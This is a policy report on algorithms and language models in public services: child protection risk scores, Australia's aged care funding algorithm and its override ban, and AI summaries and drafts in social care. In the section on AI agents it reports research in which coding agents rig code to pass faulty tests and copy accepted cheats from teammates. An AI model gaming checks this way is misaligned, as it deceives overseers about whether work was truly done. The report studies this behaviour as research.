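Officials may also lose the ability to judge cases without help. Screeners learn which details matter by reading hundreds of family histories, and they get less of that practice when they rely on a summary score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that the Allegheny staff's earlier experience with raw records had helped them spot wrong scores. If that is right, staff could catch fewer wrong scores as those skills fade.

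None of the child protection studies measured whether staff lose skill when they use a tool, and it isn't clear how much skill they had to lose. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what became of the families they had screened, so they had little chance to improve from experience even before the tool was introduced. In the Colorado trial, having a score seemed to free staff to think harder about the current allegation, which might strengthen some skills while weakening others.

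Staff turnover could have a similar effect even if no one loses a skill. Officials who remember the old practice can notice that the agency now investigates families it would once have left alone, but newcomers know only the current practice and may think a dangerous family is simply one that scores 18. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff hired after the launch would catch errors as well as their predecessors had, but could not tell from their data.

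By the 2021 interviews, at least four of Allegheny's nine participating screeners had never done the job without the tool. Staff believed they disagreed with it less than before, partly because they had grown used to it and partly because they had given up hope that their objections would change anything. To test that impression, researchers would need to compare new and experienced staff on the same cases, including some with deliberately wrong scores.

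## What happened when Australian aged care assessors could no longer override the algorithm?

Supervisors in Allegheny County could always override a "mandatory" investigation if they wrote down their reasons. Aged care assessors in Australia lost a similar power on 1 November 2025. When an older person asks for ongoing help at home, an algorithm now sets the level of funding, and the assessor who interviewed them has to accept it.

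The algorithm was part of a wider reform. In February 2021 a royal commission recommended that Australia replace its existing aged care programs with a new one and assess everyone through a single process. The federal health department built the Integrated Assessment Tool for this single process. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts the five-year assessment contracts at A$1.5 billion, and about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

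### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into the tool. The interview can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex. About 24% of assessments take place by phone. Depending on the answers, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinical instruments, standard tests that researchers have validated separately. The instruments in the trial version covered memory, mobility, continence and depression, among other things.

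The algorithm then works in three layers, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the person can and cannot do, the second covers how well their needs are already met, and the third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support. The result is a refusal of ongoing home support, a place in a program of more basic help, or one of eight funding levels in the main program, Support at Home. A separate algorithm puts people who qualify for Support at Home into priority categories, which affect how long they wait for funding.

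Assessors can also write free-text notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Officials defended the notes at a Senate hearing in April 2026, saying they help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known (*What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic). So if an assessor writes that a client's daughter is about to move overseas, the note may affect how the client spends the funding but not how much the client gets.

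An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, then approves the result. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they couldn't change it. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the decision is "to run the algorithm" and confirm that the information describes the person accurately. Dutch student grant officers were in much the same position in the early 1980s, still formally responsible for assessments a computer had worked out.

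### Trials that assumed a human decision

The department began work on prototypes in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people and could override the result. A three-month national trial followed in April 2023. It collected 22,002 assessments of real people, mainly to provide data for designing the funding levels.

The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether those data were fit for purpose. Its review, among the papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, covered the data but not the model the department was building from them. Taylor Fry's opinion mainly concerned a classification system that would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly" in 2024–25. Taylor Fry considered the possibility that a person would still make the final funding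 decision "an important consideration". The review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to do without that person. Taylor Fry also understood that the department would test the model extensively and use the results to help decide how much responsibility a human kept.

The reviewers also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale in fewer than 3% of assessments, or for fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests. The data for modelling dementia was also limited, because assessors seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

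In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override, according to evidence at the Senate hearing. The department later said that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. Those assessments may well have improved it, but they came after the decision, so they can't have been part of the original case for removing the override.

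### A manual that "clarified"

The department prepared a new edition of its assessment manual for release on 31 October 2025, the day before the new system started. In the covering email, it told staff that two chapters "clarify circumstances where the IAT Outcome can be overridden" (the IAT is the tool). Assessors could override the tool to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, for instance from level 3 to level 4.

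The word "clarify" understates the change. In talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations, officials wrote that the circumstances were "now limited". They also drafted answers to questions they expected, and one of those questions began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry had assessed the same data for a system working alongside human decisions.

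Yet the manual was not the only thing that changed. The Aged Care Act 2024 took effect on 1 November too, so the formal rules did not stand still. The power to override depended on several layers of law and practice:

| Layer | Effect on overriding a home support level |
|---|---|
| Aged Care Act 2024, section 78 | Delegates must classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules |
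| Aged Care Rules 2025, section 81-10 | Sets criteria for each level, with no mention of overriding |
| Assessment manual | Tells assessors not to do it |
| Software | Kept an override function, which asked for a reason |
| Contract management | The department monitored overrides and took up improper ones with the assessment organisations |

In *Senate Speech*, from March 2026, Senator Paul Scarr emphasised the second row. Scarr sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and he objected that nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would stop assessors from overruling the tool. The ban appeared in a user guide, which cited a rule that did not contain it. The department argued that the criteria are prescriptive, so a delegate cannot lawfully assign a person who meets the criteria for level 4 to any other level. A rule can exclude discretion without mentioning it, and the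 Ombudsman later accepted that the current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

The legal change came mostly from the Act and the rules together. The Act alone seems to have left room for a less strict system, since it allows the rules to prescribe "procedures", which could have included one for exceptions. An official also noted in October 2025 that the rules spell out the algorithm's first two layers but not the equations for the third. A person's funding level therefore depends partly on numbers that were never in the rules that went before Scarr's committee.

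The papers suggest that on 1 November assessors could still have pressed the override button and typed a reason, and that the manual and the monitoring, not the software, stopped them. The reverse happened in the Australian unemployment benefit cancellations, where Parliament had given officials discretion but the software had no option for using it.

It is a close call whether this counts as value drift. The government decided to remove the override, and the change was disclosed in the manual. But the decision came out of confidential budget deliberations, and the text announcing it was published only one day before it took effect and described it as a clarification. Parliament voted for an Act that allowed the override to be removed, but at least one senator who had examined the rules did not realise that this had happened.

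### Why the department wanted consistency

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate hearing that "the old system wasn't working". People with similar clinical needs had received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved about 20–25% of the old home care packages at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions they approved up to 60% at that level. Pugh also argued that assessors had sometimes allocated more than people needed, and pointed to A$4 billion left unspent in the old packages.

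The difference between 25% and 60% is hard to explain by need alone, although some places have sicker or more isolated populations. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave funds unused when they don't need the help, when no care worker is available nearby, or when they are saving for a bad month.

Critics of the tool tend to overlook a fairness argument for removing the override. Funds are limited, so a generous assessment in one town uses money that could have gone to someone elsewhere. An articulate family may also be better at persuading an assessor than a person living alone, so removing the override protects people who have nobody to argue for them.

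Ending overrides doesn't remove the assessor's influence, since assessors still choose how to describe a client. If many of them exaggerate a client's frailty to get around the tool, the department will have replaced open overrides, which it could count, with hidden ones.

The department could have improved consistency without banning overrides completely. It could have required a second signature for each override, or compared override rates between regions and asked those with unusual rates to explain them. At the hearing, its representatives could not say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

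Another drafted question was whether the algorithm would allow for "hardship or other extenuating circumstances". The suggested answer listed the three layers and said that people with similar characteristics and needs would receive the same funding, but it did not mention hardship. A further question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The suggested answer was that they could not, but that they should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

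### Complaints from assessors and families

Assessors complained that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgment (Aged Care Insite, *Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026). Hundreds of older people said it had downgraded them. Scarr told the Senate about a person with motor neurone disease, which only gets worse, who asked for more support but received less after reassessment than before.

Scarr also quoted a case from the Guardian. A 77-year-old woman was caring for her 83-year-old husband, who had constant back pain and was "practically immobile". The tool denied him any home support, which surprised the assessor. The published account doesn't include the answers that produced this result, but the algorithm's second layer, which accounts for how well a person's needs are already met, may explain it. If a wife does all the lifting and cooking, her husband's needs may look met on the form,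 even when an assessor in the room can see that she is close to exhaustion.

Lynda Henderson, who helped develop the tool, thought the questions were sound and blamed the "ridiculously simplistic scoring algorithm". In her view, the government's worst decision was to stop assessors from overriding it. Her criticism carries some weight because she had reason to want the tool to succeed.

A person whose partner has a brain tumour started the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. The partner was at level 3 of four under the old system and, after a reassessment, at level 3 of eight, with "a fraction of the support". If the account is complete, the loss is serious, but people who have been assessed under both systems may not be typical. The department did not reassess people when it moved them to the new program, so most of those who have been through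 both assessments are people whose circumstances led to a new one.

The priority algorithm has attracted separate complaints. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait that was acceptable under the algorithm. But waits were already long before assessors lost the override. The petition cites a television investigation which found that more than 4,800 people died waiting for care in 2024–25, a year that ended four months before the change. A person overriding the ranking could have moved the Melbourne man up the queue, but someone else would have waited longer unless the government had also paid for more places.

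### What the reviews of decisions can show

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests and finished 181, of which 24 (13%) led to a different decision. Aged Care Guide, a website for people looking for care, later published a fuller count. Reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. That means reviewers changed or set aside 24% of the decisions in closed requests, or 59% of those they ruled on.

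The second percentage is less damning than it sounds, because it covers only people who were unhappy enough to apply and persistent enough not to withdraw. If assessments continued at the previous year's rate, 800 requests in five months would be about 1% of them. But that low rate isn't reassuring, because a frail person who has just been refused help would find it hard to write to a department within four weeks.

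A reviewer bound by the same rules presumably can't set a different level just because the algorithm's answer seems wrong, so most of the changed decisions may come from mistakes in what the assessor entered. If so, the reviews are some evidence about data entry, but very little about whether the algorithm gives the right level when the data are correct.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026 after a surge in complaints. MND Australia, which represents people with motor neurone disease, welcomed the investigation but worried that it would examine the complaints and not the algorithm (MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026)).

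On 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), one concern was that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Another was that the public could not find out how an assessor's entries produced a result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and the other on having a body to audit them.

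The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. They were describing different things, since the model is simple enough for an expert to follow, but outsiders lacked the information to do so for most of its first year. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but did not yet know whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

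In its defence, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reports an admission at a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. These accounts are compatible, because the department had tested the questions on thousands of people but not the system that began in November 2025, in which nobody could change the algorithm's answer.

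MND Australia's worry was partly justified. The Ombudsman's finding of unreasonable administration is about how the department ran and explained the system, so it would stand even if the algorithm were usually right. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one.

### Attempts to restore the override

Before the Ombudsman reported, the government created an exception for people with motor neurone disease and a temporary arrangement for assessing some people twice. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, took these as an admission that the algorithm did not work. When assessors cannot override the algorithm, the government has to make an exception for a whole diagnosis, and people with an equally severe but rarer illness have to wait until the government makes one for them.

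On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill, co-sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock, to restore the override. The bill would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, supported the change with more than 150 examples of results it considered wrong, though its members have a financial interest in higher funding levels.

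The bill would restore assessors' power to override the tool, but only when they believed it had underestimated a person's needs or priority. This would help the people in the complaints but would not correct the over-allocation that the department described. It would also raise spending, which gives a government trying to control its budget a reason to oppose the bill.

The governing Labor Party opposed the bill in the Senate, but the minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would create its own form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill can't become law unless the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, also passes it. The petition's author accuses the government of blocking the bill.

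The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

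The effect of the January route will depend largely on how it defines "exceptional" and who can start it. If an assessor can refer a case during the visit, the route will work rather like an override with a second opinion. If the older person has to apply, mostly people with a determined relative will use it.

### Equal treatment and individual fit

The ban on overrides moved the institution towards equal treatment and control of spending, and away from fitting support to the individual. Equal treatment here means that people with the same assessment entries get the same money. But two such people can need different amounts of help, and the assessor is the only person in the process who meets them both.

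Nobody has published real figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the tool puts 100 people at level 4, and ten of them need level 5. With no override, all ten get too little funding. If assessors can raise the level, they might correctly move eight of the ten but also move 20 people who were fine at level 4. Then only two people get too little, but 20 get more than they need, and the extra cost may delay someone else's care. Which outcome is better depends on how much worse it is to underfund a person than to overfund one, and on how well assessors can tell who needs level 5.

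The trade publication Aged Care Insite warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and that the error rates of the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines them. The second point is doubtful as a general rule, since errors in separate tests can also cancel out. A much bigger problem for both the tool's supporters and its critics is that, according to the publication, no studies have tested how well these assessments predict the services people later use or what happens to them.

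Data on what happened to people after their assessments could settle much of the dispute. If people at the lower levels regularly leave money unspent and stay well, the department was probably right that assessors used to give too much. If they run out of money early and end up in hospital or residential care sooner than similar people did under the old system, the algorithm is reducing spending on home support by letting people deteriorate. Carers need following up too, because the health of a 77-year-old woman who lifts her husband every day won't appear in his file.

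## What do language models change when they summarise, draft and advise?

The algorithm that sets home care funding in Australia does not use the notes that assessors type. Language models are most useful for that kind of text. Offices use them to condense long files, write up conversations, draft letters and suggest what to do next. The rules still leave the decision to an official, but the official now works from facts that a model selected, in words that it supplied, and often with one option already listed first.

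### One file from visit to decision

Magic Notes, a tool that 85 UK councils use, records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and suggested actions. It follows prompts the council has agreed, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. In an invented case, a social worker uses a similar tool on a visit to Mrs Hall, who is 79 and lives alone. Mrs Hall says she manages perfectly well. Over the next hour she mentions that her daughter comes on Sundays, and that she has washed at the sink since she slipped in the bath in March.

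The summary reads: "Mrs Hall is managing well at home with support from her daughter." That is a fair account of what she said. An equally accurate summary would be: "Mrs Hall has not had a bath since a fall in March and has help one day a week." A manager who reads only the summary would probably refuse help after the first version and consider it after the second. If the tool usually writes summaries like the first, the council will start taking people's reassurances at face value, even though its eligibility rules haven't changed.

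The tool then drafts a letter from the summary, so the fall is missing from the letter too. The draft may say in its first paragraph that the council has turned Mrs Hall down and explain how she can challenge the decision. Or it may thank her warmly for her time and not explain how to challenge the decision until the second page. Either letter would meet a legal duty to tell her about her rights.

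The last item is a suggestion to close the case and send a leaflet about lunch clubs. The social worker could instead refer Mrs Hall to an occupational therapist, who might fit a bath seat. A ready-made suggestion makes that referral less likely, especially if the social worker is prone to automation bias.

The same tool could also make the council more attentive. A social worker who writes up the visit at nine in the evening may have forgotten about the bath, but it will be in the transcript.

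### What summaries leave out

How a summary describes an older woman may depend on which model writes it. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took London social workers' descriptions of 617 older people and made a copy of each with the sex changed, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith with the same illnesses. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Since only the sex differed, any consistent difference between the male and female summaries had to come from the model.

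Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences in how it described men and women, but Google's Gemma did. In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same person was a woman, Gemma described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another pair, it named the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid, but wrote that the woman had "health complications".

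Gemma had invented very little. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, where the original notes did not support the term. The gap came from omissions, which are harder to catch because checking a summary for false statements doesn't reveal them.

Gemma used the word "complex" 167 times in 3,702 summaries about men and 105 times in the same number about women, or roughly one extra use for every 60 summaries. A social worker would be unlikely to notice this difference in an ordinary caseload, and a council would have to compare a great many files to see it.

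Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary understates her illness might wait longer or get less care. Rickman did not test whether social workers would decide differently, and meeting the person would correct some false impressions. The two newer models were small ones from 2024, and other research has found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to which product to buy, but better evidence that the choice can affect whose needs stand out. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes from the experiment that selecting a model is a clinical decision. Purchasing teams may not see it that way, and LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* says it is unclear which models councils are using.

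Models can also give a misleading picture of whether a family is making progress. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. Each family's plan lists activities, such as a parent learning to control their anger, and caseworkers write a note after every contact. The researchers had a language model summarise each note and then judge from the summary whether the note showed work on an activity in the plan. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes from 100 families and asked agency staff about the doubtful ones.

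| Length of case | Agreement with the human reader (kappa) | Irrelevant notes the model counted as progress | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's typical mistake was to report progress where the human reader saw none. This happened more in longer cases, where the family's problems had often got worse.

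Some of the errors were technical. The model treated almost any mention of safety as work on a "safety plan", and it didn't recognise local hospital acronyms. It was small enough to run on an ordinary computer, which kept the files private. Today's leading models would probably make fewer of these errors.

Even with a better model, someone would still have to decide what counts as progress. One plan called for the agency to get two separated parents to work with a mediator. The parents disagreed so often that the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them. The agency staff on the research team thought managers might not count this as work on the plan, since mediation wasn't the caseworker's job, but that it could count, because caseworkers often do such things to build trust. Whoever writes the prompt has to pick one answer and apply it to every family, perhaps without realising there is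 a choice.

In the longest cases, new crises also made the plans outdated. A caseworker can't do much about a goal of better visits with a child, for example, if the parent is under house arrest. An agency that judged its staff by such a tool would push them to serve the plan before the family, much as placement rates once led employment counsellors to neglect people who were hard to place. Moon and colleagues don't propose judging staff this way. They think the models can help workers find patterns in large files, but that people should still judge progress.

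### Drafts that officials sign

In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences. According to the state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024), the agency had received a report that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The court report presented the doll as evidence that the parents supported the child's development with "age-appropriate toys".

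A doll is an age-appropriate toy, so someone checking the report in a hurry might have accepted the phrase, even though it presented a danger as a strength. A legal officer spotted problems with the report about a week after it went to the court, but the problems did not affect the outcome of the case.

The department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use. Almost 900 employees, about 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Neither figure proves that staff used it to write about a child, but the department had no rules about such tools and no way to see what staff typed into them. OVIC ordered it to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

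People edit AI drafts very little, even when the drafts express their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals, and a model turned each view into a paragraph. When asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected what they thought, they made changes only 23% of the time, and a typical edit left about 96% of the text as it was. Some paragraphs may have needed no changes, but an official signing the twentieth letter of the day has less reason to edit the wording carefully than someone whose own opinion is at stake.

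A draft may also affect what its user thinks. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analysed 1,291 writing sessions, cites earlier experiments in which biased models shifted both the opinions people expressed and the attitudes they held afterwards. An official who uses a model whose letters dwell on fraud could become slightly more suspicious of the next claimant, even when writing to that claimant without the model. This is a guess, since writing about one's opinions is quite different from applying a benefit rule under supervision. People may also be more careful if they think a tool has a point of view. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI when it was presented as having values. Users of an office tool that looks neutral would not have this reason for caution.

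If every official in an agency uses the same model, their judgments may become more alike. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) worry that one widely used system would reduce the variety of moral outlooks among officials. They draw on the idea that public services benefit from this variety because officials correct one another and some of them question bad instructions. They offer no measurements, and more uniformity might help claimants who would otherwise get an unusually strict caseworker.

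### Who gets the time that note-taking tools save

Social workers in Britain mostly like AI note-taking. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes an Ada Lovelace Institute study of 17 local authorities. Social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they help, largely because of paperwork, and many in the study said the tools freed up time. In the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the institute's Oliver Bruff said some social workers were working something like a nine-to-five day for the first time in years. They also felt more present in conversations because they weren't typing. One used the time to ask children how their day at school had been.

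The 39 people the institute interviewed also described errors. One tool recorded suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned. Some records included the weather or the family's pets when the important fact was that a child's parents were having intense arguments. One social worker called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Some social workers took two minutes to check a record, and others took so long that they saved no time. None thought they had missed errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues'. Social workers may face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors they miss, according to BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Parker adds that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder for them to spot than a false statement. But the fair comparison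 is with the notes an overworked person would have written, and Parker thinks the tools' notes may turn out to be as good or better.

Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, found that its children's social workers were working nine hours a week more than it paid them for. Staff on a different team, which works with adults, saved up to nine hours a week on administration when they piloted Magic Notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, told the webinar that he had ruled out using the tool to cut costs, but that some other areas had seen the spare time as a chance to give social workers more cases. The software could therefore make social workers more attentive in one office and more hurried in another, depending on how managers use the saved hours. The council plans to repeat its survey of how staff spend their time, which should show whether families are getting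 more of it.

Few councils seem to be looking that far. Bruff said that evaluations tend to focus on efficiency, partly because councils buy the tools to cope with a shortage of resources. The evaluation that Community Care reported found better engagement with clients as well as time savings, but Beam, the company behind Magic Notes, commissioned it.

Carers want someone to check the notes that AI writes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) surveyed 1,127 carers in England about an imaginary care assessment. Their ratings fell sharply if the description did not mention a social worker checking the AI's summary. When the description included this check, they rated the process as more transparent than one with handwritten notes, but worse for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case.

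Models are also likely to make letters plainer and help find missed entitlements, though the evidence for both is thinner. A model can rewrite an official letter in everyday English in seconds. It can also read decades of records that practitioners don't have time to read, and Rickman notes that people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know what was in their files. In Mrs Hall's case, asking the model what else she might be able to claim could turn up Attendance Allowance, a British benefit for pensioners who need help with things like washing. A council that added this question to every assessment would become more generous without changing a rule.

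But the advice would have to be right. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues blame the city for not testing the chatbot enough on local rules, and warn that public bodies may be tempted to rely on a developer's general test results instead.

### Designers outside the institution

The designers of the Dutch student grant system had student grants in mind, but a language model's developer may never have heard of the office that uses the model. The company that sells the office its software adds its own instructions, and the office then adds prompts, but both build on the developer's choices.

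Developers set out some of these choices in writing. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, OpenAI has a Model Spec, and Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. These documents cover matters such as how blunt a model should be, when it should add a warning and what it should refuse to do. When a developer trains a model to follow such rules, the rules become the default in every office that uses the model.

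A developer's default that is sensible for the general public may be bad for a particular office. For example, caution about sexual content could turn a specific allegation of child abuse into "inappropriate behaviour" in a summary. A habit of softening bad news could leave a claimant unsure whether the claim was refused. The office can often correct these problems with its own instructions, but only if it notices them. A developer's defaults may also be better than the office's habits. A model that tends to state plainly what is uncertain could improve letters that used to present an estimate as a fact. Without tests on real files, it is hard to say how often any of this happens in public offices. Schmitz and Bryson also raise the possibility that a model may favour its provider's interests.

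The defaults can also change while the office is using the tool. If the supplier switches to a newer model, refusal letters might become a little firmer or summaries a little shorter. If the change lasted, it would be an almost pure case of value drift, because nobody at the office would have chosen it.

Newer models aren't reliably fairer, either. Rickman also tested a 2019 model from each company. The gender differences were larger in Google's newer model than in its older one, while Meta's newer model had none of the differences found in its predecessor. A council that upgraded could have ended up with more bias or less, depending on its supplier.

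An agency's usual checks might not catch a model update that nobody there requested. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials, who said that data protection and security teams got involved when a project started, used a new kind of data or added a feature. Oversight generally stopped after approval, so a later update would be easy to miss. Six interviews can't show whether every government works this way. An agency can avoid such updates by running a model on its own computers, as Moon and colleagues did, but it then has to decide when to adopt improvements.

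### Agents that carry out whole tasks

An AI agent could collect the documents for a benefit claim, check them against the rules, fill in the form and send the reply. Each step involves small choices that an official used to make, such as whether to ask about a missing payslip or let it go. An official who sees only the finished claim may not know that there was a choice.

Public information about government AI agents is still limited. In June 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues described them as in their infancy. Their example is Estonia's Bürokratt, which began as a chatbot with hand-written rules. Estonia is adding a language model that can look up information in state databases, and eventually wants Bürokratt to coordinate different agencies' agents. Agents could make it much easier for people to claim what they are due, but might also swamp offices with requests. Rystrøm and colleagues also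 report that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents do administrative work.

Agents that work in teams can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to rig their code to pass the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated anyway. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check labelled any code that passed the tests as "accepted". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

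Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

Something similar could happen in an office where agents process housing benefit claims in a system that marks a claim as complete once every field has an entry. One agent might enter "no hardship" without asking the claimant, and the system would accept it. If other agents read that file and copied the shortcut, the office would stop making hardship exceptions, just as it did when its form had no field for hardship, except that every file would now have "no hardship" entered in it.

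Vaid's percentages can't be applied to such an office. All the tasks were programming problems that an agent could not pass honestly, whereas an agent handling a claim can usually ask the claimant. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, although some cheating arose without a planted example. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so how far a shortcut spreads may depend heavily on which model an agency buys.

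Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A shortcut would therefore be most likely to become an office's normal practice if new agents kept finding accepted examples of it. Offices keep case files for years, so an agent that looks up how the office handled similar claims would find those examples.

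## Which values gain and which lose?

An office that lets software make its routine decisions may become less merciful but faster and more consistent. Many researchers describe such mixed changes with a framework that Rose and colleagues published in 2015, based on a literature review and interviews with Danish local government managers. It has four "value positions", each of which combines an aim with an idea of how technology can serve it. Ranerup and Henriksen (2019), in *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, set them out roughly like this:

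| Value position | Values it contains | What technology is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | Legality, equity, accountability, durable records | Keep a secure record and standardise procedures |
| Efficiency | Value for money, productivity, performance | Automate work and cut costs |
| Service | Public service, attention to the citizen, quality | Make services easier to reach and use |
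| Engagement | Democracy, deliberation, participation | Help citizens take part in making policy |

"Professionalism" here means lawful and consistent administration, not a social worker's expertise, so a social worker who bends a rule for a desperate client acts against professionalism in this sense. These values can support each other, since a faster decision improves both efficiency and service, but they can also conflict.

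### The review of 44 articles

Busch and Henriksen (2018) reviewed 44 articles on the use of technology to influence or replace officials' judgment. They concluded that such technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. They also thought the effect depends on what policymakers want and how professionalised the officials are.

The review's categories differ from those of Rose and colleagues. Applying rules uniformly is an ethical value in the review, but Rose and colleagues place it under professionalism. The review's professional values include the quality and efficiency of decisions, and its relational values concern how officials treat people. One author can therefore report that professionalism has gained while another reports that professional values have lost, without the two contradicting each other.

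The evidence behind the review is weaker than the number of articles suggests. *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Busch, 2019) reprints the review with a table of the articles' methods. The table lists 23 as case studies, ethnographies or other qualitative work, three as surveys and one as a quantitative analysis, and gives no method for the other 17. One of those 17 is Bovens and Zouridis's account of Dutch student grants and traffic fines, so the review isn't fully independent support for their argument. Case studies are good for discovering how a value can gain or lose, but they can't establish how often that happens.

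Later reviews agree that values change but complicate the pattern. *Research on digital discretion* (Johansson, 2025) covered 168 articles and concluded that digital transformation fundamentally reshapes the value structures of frontline work. Johansson also criticised the field for studying how individual officials cope with technology while ignoring the politics behind the policies. The loss of face-to-face meetings that Northcott identified fits the finding about relational values. However, the technologies in the 2018 review included telephones, databases and websites, while *ICT and discretion* found that artificial intelligence was by far the most common technology in newer studies. Conclusions about case management systems may therefore not hold for risk scores or language models.

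### Trelleborg's automated decisions

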